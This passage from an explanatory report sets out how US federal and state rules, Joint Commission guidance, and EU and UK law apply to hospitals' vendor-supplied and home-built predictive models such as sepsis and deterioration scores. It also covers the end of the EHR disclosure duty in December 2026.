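| Federal certification of EHR software | EHR developers that seek certification | Facts about each predictive tool, and management of its risks | Ends on 28 December 2026 | Vendor models supplied with certified software |
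| Section 1557 | Hospitals that receive federal health funds | No discrimination through decision-support tools | In force, but enforcement is uncertain | Both |
| Colorado's AI act | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Yearly impact assessments, notice to patients, a way to appeal | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Both |
| Joint Commission guidance | Nobody | Local tests, monitoring, incident reporting | Voluntary | Both |
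| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and users in the EU | Human oversight, monitoring, logs | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Vendor models, and perhaps some home-built ones |

### Which models count as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, a program has to meet four criteria, which CITI Program, a training organisation, and two law firms summarise in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

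1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from certain devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports the professional's decision rather than driving it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a predictive model to meet. A nurse can add up the National Early Warning Score by hand, but can't review how a formula with 97 inputs reached a score of 68. Epic's customers could see the formula for its first sepsis model, but a nurse caring for a sick patient couldn't realistically study it.

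*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets these criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said the previous version, from 2022, had added conditions with no basis in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley calls the updates incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger call them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The four criteria are in the statute, so the FDA can't remove them by revising its guidance.

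FDA oversight of hospital models depends on what the agency enforces as well as what the law covers. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (*JAMA*, December 2025), Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write that the agency focuses on AI that works without a physician's involvement and would need a much larger budget to cover everything else. Most hospital models send their scores to a clinician, so the agency's focus may help explain why, in 2024, hospitals used a deterioration score without FDA clearance more widely than two that had it.

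For models that do count as devices, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data after a product goes on sale, but it says its authority and resources for this are limited. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including drift, but this request doesn't require anyone to monitor them. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified types of updates and the tests each update must pass.

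The legal definition of a device depends on what the software is for, not on who wrote it, so a model built by a hospital could qualify. *Regulatory and Policy Landscape*, a 2026 chapter for academic medical centres, advises centres that develop their own device software to consider a plan for updating it. In practice, the FDA's system is designed around companies that market products, and a hospital that uses its own model only on its own wards is much less visible to the agency.

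### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required EHR developers to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool in their certified software. These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. Developers must also manage the tools' risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule covers technology that supports decisions with models that derive relationships from training or example data. This broad definition includes simple regressions as well as newer methods.

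Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so an EHR company effectively needs it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies to tools supplied as part of certified software. It therefore never covered models that hospitals built themselves or bought separately from another company.

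The health department's technology office, which has dropped the name ASTP and is again called ONC, is ending the disclosure duty. Its original plan would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 and revises seven, but still ends the disclosure duty. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

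Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for removing the disclosures: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures mattered most to the people who buy, approve and check models for a hospital.

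This objection is strong. A committee deciding whether to buy a model needs to know which hospitals supplied the training data, even if a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert doesn't. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence of whether committees found the facts useful. It is also unclear how much the disclosures cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion for the whole rule. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for EHR developers, expects several of the changes to help both developers and healthcare providers, but its statement doesn't single out the disclosures.

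Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again at each update. That may work with a small vendor, but most hospitals have little bargaining power with the leading EHR company. Since 2025, the AHA survey has included a question about the share of their models for which hospitals have information on development and testing, so it may show how much of this information they lose. A fall in that share after 2026 would suggest that vendors had disclosed these facts mainly because they had to.

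### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. Any provider that takes Medicare payments has to comply, according to DLA Piper (2024), so the law covers nearly every hospital. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", regardless of who made them or whether they use AI.

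*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2025) explains the duties. The general ban on discrimination took effect in July 2024. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of the six characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

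The office suggests, but doesn't require, asking vendors about inputs, keeping a register of tools, auditing how they perform in practice and letting staff override them. For a home-built model, the hospital could have its developers document the inputs and test whether the output changes with a patient's race or sex. A large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a small provider without one. *Regulatory and Policy Landscape* goes further and describes institutions that haven't audited their models for equal performance across groups as out of line with "the spirit of the rule". Auditing may be good advice, but it is only one of the office's suggestions.

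The office's best-known example is an equation that estimates kidney function differently for Black patients. As a result, fewer Black patients were referred to kidney specialists and placed on transplant lists. A hospital could switch to a version that doesn't use race, or make sure Black patients get the referrals they would have received without the adjustment.

Most deterioration models use age, so the hospital's duty covers them. The office accepts that using age often has a sound clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation. The duty depends on a model's inputs, but many of the worst differences between groups don't come from an input that identifies the group. The invented hospital's model missed 70% of the deteriorating patients who needed an interpreter, probably because nurses recorded fewer of their symptoms. If the model used none of the six characteristics, the hospital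 would have no specific duty to look for this problem, although the general ban would still apply. DLA Piper also notes that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias.

In October 2025 a court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest remains in force. It is less certain that anyone will enforce the duties on decision-support tools. The American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance material had made the department's intentions less clear.

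HHS has since weakened a related protection. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer use disparate impact to identify discrimination under that law. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. Most bias in predictive models is of this kind. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could make the department less willing to act against a hospital whose model unintentionally works badly for one racial group.

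These changes also weaken ONC's argument for ending the disclosures. ONC pointed to the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule as the proper safeguards. But the FDA revised its guidance to reduce regulation, and the nondiscrimination rule partly depends on hospitals learning from vendors what goes into a model.

### State laws

Colorado's AI act, SB 24-205, covers "high-risk" AI used in important decisions, including those about healthcare. Organisations that use such systems would have to assess their impact every year, tell patients about the systems and let patients appeal or seek corrections. Much of the burden falls on the organisation using the system, so the act would apply to both vendor and home-built models. In 2025 legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and a hospital would need to check the current text before relying on that date or the duties described here.

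A right to appeal works poorly when a deterioration model fails to flag a patient because the patient, unlike someone turned down for a service, doesn't know of any decision to appeal. The yearly assessment would be more useful than appeals, provided that it covered patients the model missed.

Other laws often mentioned alongside Colorado's have little effect on hospital risk scores. California's AB 3030 requires disclosure when generative AI writes certain messages to patients. A federal rule for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, stops insurers from denying coverage on the basis of AI alone, but it doesn't govern a hospital's use of a sepsis model. *Regulatory and Policy Landscape* advises health systems working in several states to follow the strictest applicable law everywhere. This would be simpler than a separate process for each state, but it could add a lot of paperwork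 that a hospital's own state doesn't require.

### What the Joint Commission asks for

The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the guidance recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure with clinical, IT, safety and privacy staff, and report AI activities and adverse events to the governing board. Hospitals should test models on local data before use and keep checking accuracy and bias afterwards, more often for tools closer to patient care. They should also train staff, record AI incidents in their existing reporting systems and share them confidentially with independent organisations.

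This is closer to the practice at Duke and Stanford than anything in federal law, and it applies to vendor and home-built models alike. Under it, hospitals should also request validation results, bias data and "model cards" from vendors. "Model card" is a common name for the kind of disclosure that ONC is ending. From 28 December, vendors will be able to refuse such requests without breaking the certification rules.

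Some of the guidance is vague. Hospitals should tell patients about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate", and get consent where "relevant". Palmieri and colleagues ask what this means in practice, since doctors don't usually seek consent for each piece of technology they use. For a deterioration model that scores every patient on a ward, a general notice at admission seems more workable than separate consent.

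When the *JAMA* article appeared, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation standards, which hospitals must meet to bill insurers. A voluntary certification programme followed in June 2026. Hospitals that already monitor their models are probably the most likely to apply, so a count of certified hospitals would be a poor guide to practice at the rest. The guidance may still influence what judges consider reasonable care.

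Palmieri and colleagues argue that continuous monitoring will strain smaller hospitals, which tend to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor's assurances. They cite the 2023 AHA evaluation rates as evidence. In the 2024 survey, however, these rates varied much more with whether a hospital belonged to a multi-hospital system than with its size. The guidance will probably be hardest to follow for hospitals that have no others to share the work with, whatever their size.

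The article also compares models to doctors. Hospitals rely on state licensing instead of each assessing a physician's competence from scratch, but no equivalent licensing agency exists for AI. This useful comparison also supports some local checking, because a hospital still reviews a licensed surgeon's record and decides which operations that surgeon may perform there.

### Europe and the UK

The EU's AI Act puts duties on hospitals as well as developers. A hospital that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the developer's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The hospital must also monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the hospital has to stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

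These duties fit the case of the lost lactate results better than any of the American rules do. The hospital controlled the laboratory data, so it would have been responsible for their quality. It would also have had to keep whatever logs the system produced, but the law doesn't guarantee that those logs would contain every input.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, which *Regulatory and Policy Landscape* lists as starting in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

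As a medical device, a model counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act only if it needs an assessment by an outside body. EU device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own patients without that assessment. A home-built deterioration model could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though they would apply to a vendor's model with the same formula. A home-built triage model might still be covered through the act's separate list of high-risk uses.

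The UK has no equivalent act and relies mostly on existing rules. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, oversees software that counts as a medical device. In England, NHS safety standards for health software apply to the supplier and the organisation that installs it. Each has to name a clinician responsible for safety and keep a log of hazards. A hospital that builds its own software takes on both roles, so these standards can apply to in-house models that device law doesn't cover.

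### Who should do the checking

Broad duties on hospitals would ensure that each one checks its models locally, but hospitals would duplicate much of each other's work, and organisations that already have analysts would find it easiest. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the healthcare sector has asked HHS to support governance and help evaluate AI tools.

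*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues for a narrower approach. Pencina is Duke Health's chief data scientist. Surveillance would concentrate on AI medical devices that could seriously harm patients and are unpredictable, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Manufacturers would retest devices that adapt over time, at growing intervals if the results stay stable, and could reuse data from the original FDA review. For devices that are unpredictable by design, hospitals would collect data on errors and safety events, perhaps through the EHR. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary results in a registry, without sharing patients' records. Participation would be voluntary.

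The registry is the most promising part for hospital models because small hospitals using the same product could pool their few cases. A registry might also have shown years earlier how unevenly the first Epic sepsis model performed. It would help little with a model built in-house and used at only one hospital.

The focus on unpredictability doesn't suit most models in this field, though, because they always give the same output for the same inputs. Kopanitsa's four models had fixed formulas and still got worse. Rerunning the manufacturer's old test data through a fixed formula would give the same result every year, so it wouldn't reveal such a decline. Coleman and Pencina allow for extra tests on hospitals' own data, and for sepsis and deterioration models, those tests would have to detect most of the decline in performance.

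Vendor disclosure costs hospitals less because a vendor writes it once for all its customers. But a hospital can't learn from it how the model will perform there. The table is a judgement of how each approach would handle four failures described earlier.

| Failure | Duties on hospitals | Shared registry | Vendor disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor defines sepsis through billing codes | A careful local test could find it | Poor results at many sites would raise questions | A buyer could see it before signing, if the vendor had to state the definition |
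| A laboratory changes its lactate code | A daily count of missing values would find it | Probably too slow | No help |
| Calibration declines over two years | Found only if someone measures it | Found sooner, with more patients | No help unless the vendor publishes new results |
| A clinic double-books patients likely to miss appointments | Found only if someone asks how staff use the score | Outside a registry of medical devices | Little help |

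Vendor disclosure would help most before purchase, and hospital duties would help most afterwards, so the two don't substitute for each other.

CHAI proposed another option, a private network of testing laboratories. The Biden administration supported it, but the Trump administration opposes it. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the concern is that a coalition with many industry members could protect dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. That is a reasonable worry about who runs the laboratories, but models would still need independent tests if the network were rejected.

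Government can also check AI directly. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. The approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review, which means clinicians overturned more than half of the software's non-approvals. Insurance decisions differ from sepsis alerts, but the example shows what an organisation can learn by recording how often people reverse a model's output.

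### What no rule fully covers

The next table shows how the American rules apply to four common arrangements from 28 December 2026. It leaves out state laws and promises in contracts.

| Arrangement | Rules that apply | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| EHR developer's deterioration model without FDA clearance | Section 1557, and possibly device law | Nobody has to disclose the training data or monitor accuracy |
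| Home-built sepsis model | Section 1557, and device law in principle | Nobody outside the hospital need ever see a test result |
| Model that predicts missed appointments | The general ban on discrimination, and perhaps the duties on decision-support tools | Nobody has to check whether double-booking harms patients |
| Model that predicts unpaid bills | The general ban on discrimination | Nobody has to test the model at all |

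Administrative models, such as those used for scheduling, are hard to classify under section 1557. The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, and double-booking an appointment isn't a clinical decision. But the civil rights office includes tools for "health care operations" and "allocation of resources" that affect care, and Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists eligibility tools and software that reviews whether care is necessary. If a clinic's double-booking mostly affects wheelchair users, the hospital could face a complaint of disability discrimination whether or not the scheduling model counts as a decision-support tool.

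A hospital has to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use age, race or sex, including models that arrive in a software update. But after 28 December, the certification rules won't require an EHR developer to describe these new models.

A hospital could follow every binding federal rule and still run an uncleared deterioration model for a month with a broken feed of lactate results. Section 1557 concerns discrimination, but a broken feed can affect all patients equally. The Joint Commission's guidance calls for continuous monitoring, but a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation.
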